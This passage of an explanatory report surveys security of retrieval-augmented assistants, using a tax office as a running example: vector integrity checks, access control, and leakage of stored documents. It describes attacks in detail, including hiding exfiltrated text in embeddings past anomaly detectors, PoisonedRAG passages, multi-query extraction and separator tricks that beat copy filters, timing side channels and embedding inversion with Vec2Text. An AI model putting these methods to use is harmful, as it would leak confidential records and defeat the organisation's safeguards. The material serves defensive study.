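Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested the check between different processors on a desktop and an Apple laptop, and between the desktop and the Raspberry Pi. When the verifier required exact equality, it accepted about 91 percent of honest BGE-M3 vectors in 8-bit storage and at least 99.99 percent of product-quantised vectors. With a suitable allowance near the boundaries between intervals, it accepted all of them. Coarse formats make a tolerance check useless, but they suit this method best because rounding noise rarely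 moves a value from one wide interval to the next.

The fourth step replaces the codes, so a dishonest publisher can't choose between two codes near each boundary. Without this step, that choice exposed at most 0.16 percent of SQuAD questions. The verifier could also skip the comparison and replace all the codes. Search results would be the same, but the office would not learn that someone had tampered with the pack. In the FAISS experiment, the check detected all 60 tampered documents.

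The check confirms that the vector matches the text, but it doesn't test whether the text is true. A PoisonedRAG passage that copies the sole trader's question passes, because its wording produces a vector close to that of the question.

### Cost and untested cases

Every check of this kind requires a full embedding pass, which ready-made vectors were supposed to avoid. A device that can run this pass can discard the publisher's vectors and search with its own. With MiniLM, the Raspberry Pi embedded the SQuAD passages, cut into 1,745 pieces, in 73 seconds at full precision, compared with the 29 minutes it had needed with BGE-M3. Checking eight passages per second while the language model was answering slowed text generation by 23 to 31 percent.

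On an Apple M2 laptop's processor, MiniLM took 277 seconds for the 57,638 financial documents, and BGE-M3 took 966 seconds for 5,000. At those speeds, the tax office's 60,000 passages would take about five minutes with MiniLM and more than three hours with BGE-M3, if their lengths were similar. The office could run the check at night or when a pack arrives, so users would not have to wait for it.

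Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested only two embedding models, English text and indexes that compare the question with every stored vector. Many large stores instead search a graph that links neighbouring vectors. Someone who alters the links could hide a passage without changing its vector or text. The verifier can't reliably check the links by rebuilding the graph, because the rebuilt graph may differ even if nobody tampered with the original. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports that hnswlib, a common graph search library, gave reproducible results at its default search depth only when one thread added the vectors in a fixed order. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also didn't test specialised AI chips or attackers who change both text and vectors. The allowance near the boundaries comes from measurements on particular machines,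 so an office would have to measure it again after changing its hardware or software.

### Hiding data inside vectors

An attacker can also use vectors to carry information out of an organisation. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) considers an insider who can write to the ingestion program and read backups of the store. Security software scans outgoing documents, which prevents her from sending them out, but it doesn't examine the numbers in a vector. She therefore hides the text of a staff-only note in the vectors of harmless passages and takes a backup.

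In the most effective method, she treats two numbers in a vector as a point on a plane and rotates it by an angle that encodes part of the message. With 1,024 possible angles, each pair holds 10 bits. An accomplice who has the original vectors and knows the pairs can read off the angles. For a vector of d numbers and b bits per pair, the capacity is

$$C=\lfloor d/2\rfloor\cdot b\ \text{bits}.$$

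A vector of 3,072 numbers can therefore hold 15,360 bits, or 1,920 bytes. But a vector filled to capacity no longer resembles the original, so the search stops finding the passage. To keep a cosine similarity of about 0.7, the insider can use only about 410 pairs, which hold about 512 bytes, or roughly 85 words.

Wanger tested two standard anomaly detectors. On every model and collection, both did about as well as guessing at detecting very small rotations (AUROC near 0.5). Rotations that carried a useful message were easier to detect. On 16,763 medical passages, the better detector's AUROC was 0.83 to 0.92 for a 64-byte message and at least 0.99 for 128 bytes. Attackers who knew the detector could make altered vectors look normal, but Wanger did not test whether those vectors could also carry a message. Recomputing the vectors from the text would erase the message even if it had not been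 detected.

### VectorPin and the dishonest signer

Wanger's proposed defence, VectorPin, attaches a signed record to each vector. The record contains a hash of the vector, a hash of the source text, the name of the embedding model and the time of signing. A verifier checks the signature, hashes the stored vector and text, and compares the results with the record. This detects every alteration made after signing, including the smallest rotation of the vector. The comparison can be exact because the verifier hashes the stored vector instead of running the embedding model again.

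For the same reason, VectorPin does not stop a dishonest signer. If the attacker at the finance ministry pairs the flood note with a vector aimed at the general deadline question and then signs the record, both hashes match and the named model is the expected one. The signature proves that someone signed this combination with the ministry's key, but not that the model would produce this vector from this text. Anyone who steals the key can do the same. Wanger acknowledges both limits and assumes that ingestion is trustworthy up to signing.

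That assumption matters for VectorSmuggle too, because the insider it describes can write to the ingestion program. If she alters a vector before the program signs it, the signature protects her hidden message. Wanger recommends that the embedding service sign each vector as soon as the model produces it. This helps only if the insider can't control that service or its key.

Unless the signer fills in optional fields, the record doesn't identify its database entry, so someone could copy a passage with its vector and record into another collection and the check would still succeed. A store that keeps only product-quantised codes can't return the exact vector that the signer hashed, so even a genuine vector would fail the check. Such a store needs the code-level check. That check can also run before signing, so that the signer approves only vectors that an independent verifier has recomputed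 from the text.

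## Who may read what: access control during retrieval

Access control stops people from retrieving passages they are not allowed to read, such as the tax office's criteria for selecting returns for audit. A passage can need this restriction even when it is authentic, true and stored with the right vector.

### Identity, roles and attributes

Authentication establishes who a user is, for example through a password. Authorization determines whether that user may read or write a given item. An assistant can identify a taxpayer correctly and still show her a staff-only note if nobody programmed the authorization step.

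The simplest record of permissions is an access control list, which names the users who may read a particular note. With 10,000 notes, one new employee may mean changes to thousands of lists. Under role-based access control, the office gives each role, such as auditor or helpdesk clerk, a set of notes, and gives each employee one or more roles. Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *HoneyBee*, define the documents open to a user u as

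$$\mathrm{acc}(u)=\bigcup_{r\,\in\,\mathrm{roles}(u)}\mathrm{docs}(r)$$

An employee who is both an auditor and a trainer can read the notes for both roles. Organisations usually have far fewer roles than users, and the roles change less often.

Attribute-based access control bases each decision on facts about the user, the item and the situation. A rule might let an officer read a company's file if the file belongs to her district and the case is still open. Expressing this with roles would take a separate role for every district. But an outdated attribute, such as a closed case still marked as open, produces a wrong decision.

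### An assistant with more rights than its user

The ingestion program has to read all 10,000 notes to index them, so the easiest design gives the assistant an account that can read everything too. The assistant then becomes a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. When a taxpayer asks about audits, it retrieves the staff-only criteria because they match the question best. Instructing the model not to reveal staff-only material leaves the model as the only safeguard, even though it has already received the text and doesn't always follow instructions.

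The ranking does not prevent this, because a document's similarity to a question is unrelated to who may read it. *Securing the Agent* (2026) examined systems that serve several organisations, called tenants, from one store. Without a permission check, the search returned other tenants' data in 98 to 100 percent of the probes. Such a high rate is unsurprising if the tenants store similar documents. For example, if twenty companies keep similar contracts in one index, most of the contracts closest to one company's question will belong to the others. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports that OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, warns of the same leak between users of shared vector databases.

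Retrieval should run with the user's access rights, and ordinary software, not the model, should enforce them. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) applies this to an agent that queries a property management company's database. The agent's tools have no parameter for choosing a tenant, so the model cannot request another tenant's data, and the server takes the permitted tenants from the user's credential. In three tests, the server returned an unexpected error code but still refused the request. An agent limited to its user's rights can still misuse them if it follows instructions hidden in a document, which calls for isolation between the store and the model.

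### Before, inside or after the search

| Place of the check | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | The system compares the question only with passages the user may read | Needs extra indexes or a slower scan |
| Inside the index | The search runs through a shared index and skips forbidden passages on the way | Needs a special index and can miss permitted passages |
| After the search | The system finds the closest passages in the whole store and then removes the forbidden ones | Loses results, and forbidden text has already left the index |

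Suppose a temporary clerk may read 500 of the 10,000 notes, or 5 percent, and these are spread evenly over all subjects. For simplicity, each note is one passage. If the system finds the ten closest notes and then removes the forbidden ones, it keeps on average

$$10\times 0.05=0.5$$

notes. The chance that none of the ten is permitted is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so most of the clerk's questions get no support from the store at all. The system could fetch more notes before filtering. It would need 200 to keep ten on average, and even then it would keep fewer than ten about 45 percent of the time.

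In practice, permissions are rarely spread evenly, which can make the problem better or worse. A clerk who may read only the notes on inheritance tax, and asks only about inheritance tax, will lose few results. A taxpayer who asks about audits may get no results at all, because the ten closest notes could all be staff-only while the public note on taxpayers' rights during an audit ranks twelfth. Checking permissions before the search would have put that note first. She may also infer from the empty result that the office has notes on the subject that she can't see.

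Late checks also carry a greater risk of leaks, because the forbidden text has already reached the program that filters it. A bug in that program can pass the text on, and a log or an error message may record it. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of defences, concludes that checking late is far riskier than checking early. It cites an experiment by Namboothiri in which a system that searched first and filtered afterwards exposed unauthorized passages in 86.1 percent of queries. The survey classes this as a result about retrieval, so it does not show how often forbidden information appeared in an answer.

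### Why a shared index struggles with narrow permissions

HNSW is a common graph index for large stores. The search follows links between neighbouring vectors towards the question's vector and keeps a list of the best candidates so far. A longer list slows the search but improves recall, the share of the best permitted passages that the search finds.

In the model used by Zhong and colleagues, recall at first grows in proportion to the length of this list:

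$$\text{recall}\approx\frac{\ell\cdot s}{k}$$

Here ℓ is the number of candidates, s is the share of passages that the user may read, and k is the number of results she wants. With 40 candidates, s = 0.05 and k = 10, the recall is 0.2, so the clerk gets two of the ten notes she should have got. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, express the same problem as an inflation factor, the number of passages in an index divided by the number that the role may read:

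$$\lambda=\left\lceil\frac{\text{passages in the index}}{\text{permitted passages in the index}}\right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. For the clerk, λ is 20, so a search that normally keeps 100 candidates has to keep 2,000.

If the search skips forbidden passages and follows only links between permitted vectors, there may be too few links to get from one part of the graph to another. An index called ACORN gives every vector more links so that the permitted part usually stays connected.

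### Indexes built around permissions

The opposite extreme is a separate index for each role. Suppose taxpayers may read 6,000 of the office's notes, officers may read those and 3,000 more, and auditors may read all 10,000. Three separate indexes would hold 6,000 + 9,000 + 10,000 = 25,000 entries, or 2.5 times the original number. Each search would be fast and cover only permitted notes, but storage grows quickly when many roles may read the same notes. In four sets of simulated permissions with 100 roles and 1,000 users, Zhong and colleagues calculated that one index per role would take 3.5 to 7 times the storage of a shared index, and one index per user would take up to 408 times the storage.

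HoneyBee, the system they propose, tries to minimise the average search time within a storage limit and a minimum recall set by the owner. It starts with all the notes in one partition. It then repeatedly moves roles out of the largest partition, together with copies of the notes they need, choosing the moves that save the most search time for each extra copy. A table records which partitions each user has to search. With a storage limit of 1.6, HoneyBee might give the tax office one partition with the 6,000 notes taxpayers may read and another with all 10,000 for officers and auditors. Taxpayers' searches would never touch a forbidden note. Officers would still need a filter, but it would exclude only 10 percent of the notes in their partition.

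Zhong and colleagues tested HoneyBee on a million Wikipedia entries. It answered queries up to six times as fast as a shared index filtered after the search, and used 1.4 times as much storage. The permissions were artificial but modelled on structures common in companies.

Han and colleagues criticise HoneyBee for keeping all of a role's notes in a single partition, which wastes storage when roles overlap only partly. Their method, VEDA, first puts notes with exactly the same readers into the same block. In the tax office, the blocks would be the 6,000 notes for everyone, the 3,000 for officers and auditors, and the 1,000 for auditors alone. Each note is stored only once at this stage, and an auditor's search covers all three blocks. With many irregular roles, the number of blocks could approach the number of notes, so VEDA merges some blocks and copies others until it reaches the storage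 limit. It stores small groups without a graph, because comparing the question with every vector in them is faster.

Each search starts with the indexes that contain only permitted notes. If the tenth-best note found there has a distance of 0.3 from the question, a mixed index is worth searching more deeply only if it may contain a closer note. On three datasets, VEDA was about 9 to 43 times as fast as HoneyBee, and its variant EffVEDA was about 8 to 33 times as fast. EffVEDA took 2 to 4 seconds to divide a million vectors, instead of 77 to 1,339 seconds. Han and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, using one role per query. They also found that a shared index with a late filter is more efficient when a user may read most of the store. An office where nearly everything is public therefore has little reason to build partitions for speed.

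Partitioning still requires a permission check, because mixed partitions need a filter and somebody has to assign the right notes to the right roles. Other researchers try to build permissions into the vectors by transforming or encrypting them.

### Row-level security in the database

A database can also enforce permissions on each row of a table. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can attach a policy to the table that holds the passages. The database then applies the policy to every query, so a programmer who forgets to filter the results doesn't cause a leak.

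Liu and colleagues report that row-level security reduced leakage between tenants from 0.2 percent to zero over 1,000 queries. The figures come from *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026), which compared two versions of a retrieval system using 50,000 documents from 20 tenants, stored in PostgreSQL. One version searched the vectors first, looked up the permissions in a separate table and combined the results in application code. The other searched and checked permissions in a single database query.

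This is weaker evidence than the survey suggests. The 0.2 percent rate is two queries in 1,000, and Budigi and Sirigiri produced those leaks by simulating bugs in the application's filter, so the rate depends on the bugs they chose and does not show how often real applications leak. Both sides of the comparison used PostgreSQL, including the one that represents a specialised vector database. The query printed in the paper also names the tenant and the permitted users in its own conditions, which a programmer could leave out as easily as a filter in the application, and only a policy attached to the table prevents that mistake.

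Budigi and Sirigiri also found that queries limited by tenant and category took 0.46 milliseconds in the single-query version and 1.77 milliseconds in the other version. They did not report recall. With 20 tenants of equal size, each would own 5 percent of the documents, and a filtered search over that small a share can miss most of the best results. Zhong and colleagues used PostgreSQL's row-level security as their example of filtering after the search, because the database searches the shared vector index first and then applies the policy. Putting the rule in the database therefore protects against forgotten filters but does not by itself prevent lost results.

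It also does not hide everything about the forbidden rows. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) recovered hidden records from PostgreSQL by measuring how long queries took. Applying the policy first often prevents the database from using an index, so for simple comparisons PostgreSQL may find the matching rows first and check the policy afterwards. A query that matches a hidden row then takes slightly longer than one that matches nothing, although both return an empty result.

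The test used invented records for a million patients, and the attacker was a doctor allowed to see only one clinic's patients. The doctor asks whether any patient has a social security number in a certain range, times the reply, and halves the range each time the timing indicates a match. About 30 correct steps can find one number among a billion. The whole search succeeds about 97 percent of the time if each step is 99.9 percent accurate, but only 74 percent of the time if each step is 99 percent accurate. When the policy had to look up the doctor's clinic in another table, repeating each measurement up to four times gave 99.9 percent accuracy even on a very busy server. With a simpler, faster policy, a single measurement was right only 73 percent of the time on an otherwise idle server.

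Search engines can leak information about hidden documents through their ranking scores. In Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, the score of a visible document depends partly on how common each word is in the entire collection, including hidden documents. Espiritu and Cash used this to recover words, and in some cases approximate passages, from documents they were not permitted to read.

To carry out these attacks, someone must control the queries and see exact times or scores. A taxpayer who types questions into the assistant can do neither, and the seconds the language model takes to write an answer would probably hide the difference in timing. The attacks are much easier for an analyst who can query the database directly, or for anyone using an agent that writes database queries on request. Searching an index that contains only permitted passages avoids this kind of leak, because no hidden rows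 affect the search's speed or scores.

### Following links in a knowledge graph

Some systems search for passages by similarity and then follow links in a knowledge graph to find related facts. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) shows that this combination can leak data that a similarity search alone would not. Suppose a taxpayer asks about an expenses form. The search returns a public note about the form, which passes the permission check. The graph links the form to everything else that mentions it, including a staff-only rule that large claims on this form trigger an audit. If the system doesn't check permissions again after following the links, it adds the rule to the prompt. This leak can happen without anyone planting data, because public and staff-only notes naturally mention the same forms, companies and people.

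Xu and colleagues describe the defence as checking authorization at every step through the graph. The program may load the linked rule only if the taxpayer has permission to read it. The office must also decide what the program should do when it can reach a permitted fact only through a forbidden one. Stopping at the forbidden fact loses a useful result, but passing through it may reveal that a connection exists.

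The check at every step depends on correct permission labels. According to Liu and colleagues, Thornton's defences remained vulnerable when 5 to 10 percent of the documents' labels were randomly wrong. Repeating the check does not help, because each check of a note reads the same wrong label. A simple calculation shows why a small error rate matters. If a search through the graph reaches 20 staff-only notes, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of carrying a public label, the chance that at least one gets through is

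$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%.$$

At 10 percent, it is 88 percent. The office can reduce the damage by treating notes without a label as staff-only and by copying labels from the system where staff maintain them. Letting a model guess who may read a note is less reliable. ARBITER, an AI-based filter for user roles cited by Liu and colleagues, was right for 85 percent of 389 queries and did slightly worse than a fixed filter.

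Of the 118 studies in the survey, 26 have a main result about access or retrieval, and 96 percent of those report an improvement. This offers limited reassurance, because in almost all 118 studies researchers tested their own defences, mostly against attacks they had implemented themselves.

### Permissions that change after indexing

An index usually stores a copy of each note's permissions. If the office reclassifies a public note as staff-only, taxpayers can still retrieve it until someone updates the copy. The same delay can hide a newly published note from people who need it. Budigi and Sirigiri measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between updating a document's metadata and its vector when these were in separate tables, and no gap when a single transaction updated both. The gap is much longer in an office that copies permissions into its index every night.

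Storing roles in the index makes some changes easier. When an auditor moves to the helpdesk, the office changes her roles without editing the notes. With HoneyBee, a new user in an existing role needs only an entry in the table of partitions. Reclassifying a note is harder, because the office has to find every partition with a copy. Han and colleagues assume that permissions stay fixed while VEDA builds its indexes, and discuss later changes separately. They point out that removing many vectors from a single large graph can break its connections and force the owner to rebuild it. Some indexes only mark a vector as deleted. *Ghost Vectors*, a study cited by Liu and colleagues, found that such vectors stay in the index until the next rebuild, and that someone with access to the index may still recover text from them.

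A late check is useful here in addition to an early one. The system filters by the permissions stored in the index, finds ten passages, and then asks the original document system whether the user may still read them. This second check rarely removes many results, since the stored permissions are mostly right, and it catches notes that the office has recently restricted. It adds ten lookups per question, and the assistant has to refuse or wait if the document system is down.

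### Cached answers

To save time, an assistant may store an answer and reuse it when someone asks the same question again. If an auditor asks how the office chooses returns for audit, the assistant may correctly answer from the staff-only criteria. A taxpayer who asks the same question an hour later could receive the auditor's stored answer, and because the assistant would not search again, none of the retrieval checks would run. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in retrieval-augmented generation, lists caches, logs and conversation histories among the places where stored answers can leak.

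The office can store the asker's permissions with each answer and reuse the answer only for someone with the same permissions. This makes the cache less useful, especially under attribute-based rules, where few people may have identical rights. When the office restricts a note, it also has to discard the stored answers that drew on it, which requires a record of the passages behind each answer. The auditor who moves to the helpdesk may also still find the criteria in her old chats, although a new search would not return them.

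### Summaries of mixed documents

A note can contain both public and restricted information, such as the rules for waiving a penalty followed by the amount below which officers needn't ask for evidence. If the whole note has one label, the office has to either hide the rules or reveal the amount. Labelling each passage separately solves this, provided that ingestion doesn't put text from both parts in the same passage.

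Summaries bring the problem back. Suppose the ingestion program writes an overview of penalties from 39 public notes and one staff-only note. The safe rule is to let only those people read the overview who may read every source:

$$\mathrm{readers}(\text{summary})=\bigcap_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{readers}(d_i)$$

Here d₁ to d_n are the sources. One staff-only note among them then hides the entire overview from taxpayers, even if the overview uses nothing from that note. The office can avoid this by having the program write a separate summary for each role, using only the notes that role may read, though this takes more processing and storage. The descriptions that LightRAG derives from several documents for its graph need the same treatment.

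Another approach is to give the model the mixed material and control what it writes. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, note that a model with restricted text in its prompt can exceed the user's rights by using, combining or drawing conclusions from that text. They compared the model's internal numbers for the same question under different permission levels and found that the differences lay mostly along a few directions. For one model with 3,584 numbers per layer, 13 directions accounted for 80 percent of the variation. PERMIT learns a small adjustment along such directions for each permission level and applies it while the model writes. In tests on medical documents with four roles and four permission levels for each role, 0 to 2.5 percent of the answers disclosed restricted information. The upper figure, one answer in 40, is too high for the audit criteria. The method is better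 suited to adjusting the amount of detail in an answer than to protecting a secret that the office could have left out of the prompt.

### Secrets inferred from permitted documents

Access control can work correctly and still fail to keep a secret, because a reader may be able to infer it from documents they are allowed to read. Suppose one public report states that the tax office audited 12 businesses on an island last year, and another states that 11 of them were outside the fishing industry. The public company register lists only one fishing business on the island. A taxpayer can pass every permission check, read all three documents, and work out that the office audited that company, even though its audit file is staff-only.

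People could make such inferences before AI systems existed, but they had to find the right documents and notice the connection. An assistant can retrieve all three for one question and do the subtraction. It can also do this in steps, over several harmless-looking questions, so that no single answer contains the secret.

Liu and colleagues measured how much several questions can reveal in a related setting, where the model could use certain documents but not quote them. A filter that removed matching eight-word sequences reduced the copying of longer stretches to zero. An automated attacker that asked three questions, adapting to each reply, still recovered 48 percent of the hidden facts from a system using Qwen3 8B, because the filter did not block paraphrases.

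The office can partly prevent such inferences by withholding counts so small that they identify a company, as statistical agencies do, or by forbidding the assistant to combine certain documents in one answer. Both measures require someone to foresee the inference, and a user can still combine separate answers herself. Limiting the number of questions slows her down, but it also affects honest users, and she may get around the limit with a second account.

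## What stored vectors and answers reveal about the documents

Permission checks control which passages the assistant retrieves for each user, but they don't apply to someone who copies the index itself, for example from a backup or a cloud provider's server. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) describes a common assumption that such a copy is harmless because a vector keeps a text's meaning but not its wording. Information may leak in three ways: someone may reconstruct text from the vectors, extract passages through the assistant's answers, or work out whether a particular document is in the store.

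### What a copied index contains

A vector index often comes with readable text, because the assistant needs the passages for its prompt and many databases keep each passage next to its vector. If the tax office leaves such a database open to the internet, or its login check is faulty, a stranger can read the notes without any special technique. *SoK* lists unsafe storage among the causes of leaks. In the experiments on vectors, the attacker already has the vectors, so the results don't measure how often real databases are exposed.

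Even if the office keeps the passages on its own server and gives the cloud provider only the vectors, anyone with access to the vectors and the same embedding model can test guesses about the text. An employee of the provider could embed the sentence "Company A is under investigation for unpaid VAT" and look for a stored vector close to it. A close match suggests that the office has a note on the subject, although a note clearing the company might be just as close.

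### Reconstructing text from a vector

Embedding inversion doesn't require a guess. *ctELM* (2026) describes an early method, GEIA, which feeds the vector to a language model in place of the first word and trains the model to write out the original sentence. Vec2Text, introduced by Morris and colleagues in 2023, adds repeated correction:

1. The attacker embeds millions of her own texts with the embedding model that the target uses, which gives her pairs of texts and vectors.
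2. She trains one model, the inverter, to write a first guess at a text from its vector.
3. She embeds the guess and compares the result with the stolen vector.
4. A second model, the corrector, receives both vectors, the difference between them and the guess, and writes a better guess.
5. She repeats the last two steps until the guess stops getting closer.

If e is the stolen vector, φ the embedding model and x_t the guess after t corrections, then

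$$x_0=\mathrm{Inv}(e),\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Cor}\big(e,\ \varphi(x_t),\ e-\varphi(x_t),\ x_t\big).$$

For a staff-only note, the first guess might be "Officers check large expense claims" and a later one "Officers audit expense claims above £5,000". The attacker only needs to run the embedding model on her own texts, without seeing its internals.

In its best setting, Vec2Text exactly recovered 92 percent of 32-token texts (roughly 24 words). Elaasar and Lopes retrained it for two newer commercial embedding models and for GTR-base, an older open one. They tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories, allowing at most five corrections. The table shows the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

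| Type of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests about health | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General requests | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| The general requests, paraphrased | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

These rates show that some vectors can be turned back into text, but not how much of the tax office's store an attacker could read. The texts were about a dozen words long, much shorter than most passages. The health requests were not medical records, and many may follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which would make them easier to guess. In one experiment cited by Liu and colleagues, an unadapted Vec2Text model almost completely failed on real clinical notes, scoring 0.009 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording that runs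 from 0 to 1.

Counting only exact matches may also understate the damage, because a reconstruction with one wrong word can still reveal the secret. But if the wrong word is the secret itself, such as the threshold for an audit, the secret may stay hidden. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often names and numbers were reconstructed correctly.

Training both models for the OpenAI embeddings took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. An attacker only has to train them once and can then use them on any store built with the same embedding model.

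Newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, a 2025 method in which the attacker trains a text generator for her own embedding model on public data. She then uses a few leaked vectors and query access to the victim's embedding model to learn a linear map from the victim's vectors to her own. Zero2Text, from 2026, needs no leaked text-vector pairs or prior training. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker embeds them through the victim's embedding service. She then selects the best candidates with the help of a map that she updates after each round.

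According to *Embedding Inference Attack*, every reconstruction attack it compares requires either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs. An office can therefore make inversion harder by keeping its own embedding model private, whereas a commercial model is available to every other customer. A private model still does not guarantee protection. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) points to methods that can align two embedding spaces without any pairs.

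### Coaxing passages out through answers

An ordinary user can extract text without seeing a vector, by asking questions that lead the assistant to repeat what it retrieved. The eight-word filter from the previous section removes copied wording but lets paraphrases through, so an assistant could still reveal the audit rule by answering "claims over five thousand pounds get a second look". Liu and colleagues tested the filter on 192 documents, half from Wikipedia and half scientific papers. People had written three questions about the facts in each document, and the attacker never saw these questions.

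The table shows results for Qwen3 8B after three adaptive queries, on 40 retrieved documents that users were not allowed to quote. "Copied" means the attacker obtained at least 20 consecutive tokens.

| Protection | Documents copied | Hidden facts recovered | Source document identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 60.0% | 25.0% |
| Eight-word filter | 0% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| Filter and an instruction to summarise | 0% | 39.2% | 40.0% |
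| Filter and permission check | 0% | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| All three | 0% | 27.5% | 30.0% |

The filter alone reduced the number of recovered facts from 72 to 58 out of 120, and even this small improvement is uncertain because there were so few documents.

With the filter in place, the attacker recovered 3.3 percent of the facts after one query, 5.0 percent after two and 48.3 percent after three, so a test with a single query would have made the filter look almost perfect. Of the 118 studies in the survey, 51 allowed the attacker only one query, and 11 allowed several queries adapted to the replies.

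With the filter, the attacker recovered 63 percent of the facts from Wikipedia but only 24 percent of those from scientific papers. Some of the recovered Wikipedia facts may have come from the model's training rather than the store. In a separate set of answers that people judged, the filter reduced the number that revealed a substantial part of the source from 6 of 18 to none with Qwen3 8B, but only from 12 of 18 to 7 with Phi-4 14B.

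A filter must also recognise disguised copies. When the attacker had the assistant insert separators into the copied text, a simple version of the filter missed 44 of 46 copies. A version that removed such changes before comparing caught all 46. In tests with four other models, the filter changed 7 to 17 percent of ordinary answers but lowered their average score by at most 1.1 points out of 100.

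Stronger protection can make answers and retrieval much worse. Liu and colleagues cite a method that drops passages according to their distance from the question. It reduced copying but lowered the ROUGE-L score of ordinary answers from 0.39 to 0.13. In another study, replacing names and other identifying details before indexing reduced the share of relevant passages found by up to 35 percent. A third defence blocked extraction requests in English but still leaked on 7.5 percent of those in Arabic and 17.5 percent of those in Swahili.

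### Finding out whether a document is in the store

In a membership inference attack, the attacker has a document, or knows enough about it to recognise it, and wants to know whether the store contains it. Suppose a company finds a draft letter in which an employee reports the company to the tax office, but doesn't know whether the employee sent it. The company could ask the tax office's assistant about a detail that appears only in the letter. If the answer includes that detail, the letter is probably in the store, so the employee probably sent it.

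Someone may be able to tell from a system's answers whether it contains a particular document. A filter for copied words doesn't prevent this, because the document's text may never appear in an answer. Data owners can use the same method to check whether someone else's system contains their documents.

Abouelenein and Torki (2026), whose results Liu and colleagues report, tested a way of building a store that makes it harder to tell which documents it contains. Their method uses SimHash, which gives each vector a short code that similar vectors tend to share, and adds randomness when it groups vectors by these codes. Their attack correctly judged whether a document was in the store 70.22 percent of the time without the protection and 53.60 percent with it, while accuracy on the system's normal task fell by 2.6 percent. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time if half the tested documents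 were in the store. However, even if the attacker does little better than guessing on average, they could still identify a few documents with confidence, and the letter might be one of them.

### What differential privacy guarantees

The randomness in that experiment follows a rule called differential privacy, which limits how much one document can affect what an observer sees. Take two stores, D and D′, that differ in a single document. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

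$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

When ε is small, every result is almost equally likely with and without the document. If the document has an even chance of being in the store, no membership test can be right more often than

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

This limit is 52 percent for ε = 0.1, 73 percent for ε = 1, and more than 99.99 percent for ε = 10. At ε = 10, the guarantee alone therefore rules out almost nothing, although real attacks may perform far below the limit.

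Each answer uses up some of the privacy budget, so the total ε grows with the number of questions. Liu and colleagues report that one system, Private-RAG, answers hundreds of questions with a total ε of about 10, where adding up the ε of every answer would give about 1,000. It keeps the total low by tracking a separate budget for each document and permanently withdrawing any document whose budget runs out. In the tax office, the note on filing deadlines would probably be among the first withdrawn, because so many taxpayers ask about it. The office could exempt public notes and reserve the budget for confidential ones.

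A smaller ε lowers the quality of the model's output. When another method added noise to the model's choice of words with ε between 0.01 and 0.05, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose uncontrollably. The definition also covers only one document at a time, so if five staff notes mention the same audit rule, the guarantee for that rule weakens from ε to 5ε.

### Encrypting vectors while preserving distances

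Ordinary encryption would hide the vectors from the cloud provider, but the provider could then no longer search them. Ye, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption*, propose a compromise called CAPRISE. The office multiplies each vector by a secret number s and adds random noise before uploading it. It does the same to each question, with less noise:

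$$e_i'=s\,e_i+\lambda_i,\quad \|\lambda_i\|<\tfrac{3}{8}s\beta,\qquad\qquad e_q'=s\,e_q+\eta,\quad \|\eta\|<\tfrac{1}{8}s\beta$$

Together, the two noise terms change the distance between a question and a passage by less than sβ/2. A passage that is closer to the question than another by more than β therefore stays closer after encryption. The provider finds the nearest encrypted vectors and returns the matching encrypted passages, which the office decrypts.

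Ye and colleagues ran Vec2Text on GTR-base vectors of web passages, with s = 3 and β = 0.2. Encryption lowered the reconstructions' BLEU score, which measures shared sequences of up to four words on a scale from 0 to 100, from 83 to 12. The F1 score, a looser measure of overlap, fell from 0.95 to 0.49. The reconstructions therefore still overlapped considerably with the originals, though some of the overlap may be common words such as "the".

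This result doesn't show that the encryption would withstand an attacker who knows how it works. Embeddings often have length 1, and dividing an encrypted vector by its length then removes the secret number s. With β = 0.2, the remaining noise turns the vector by at most about 4.3 degrees. An attacker could train an inverter on vectors with that much noise, but Ye and colleagues report only the standard attack. If the office encrypts the same passages again every night with fresh noise, a provider that keeps 100 copies can average them and reduce the noise to about a tenth. Liu and colleagues list another method of adding noise to vectors among the defences that adaptive attackers have overcome.

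The guarantee for search is also weak at this setting. In the earlier example of a question about filing online, the five closest passages had similarities of 0.86 to 0.75, which correspond to distances of 0.53 to 0.71 for vectors of length 1. These distances differ by at most 0.18, which is less than β, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that any two of the passages keep their order. Random noise will usually disturb the order less than this worst case, but Ye and colleagues don't report how many of the right passages the encrypted search finds.

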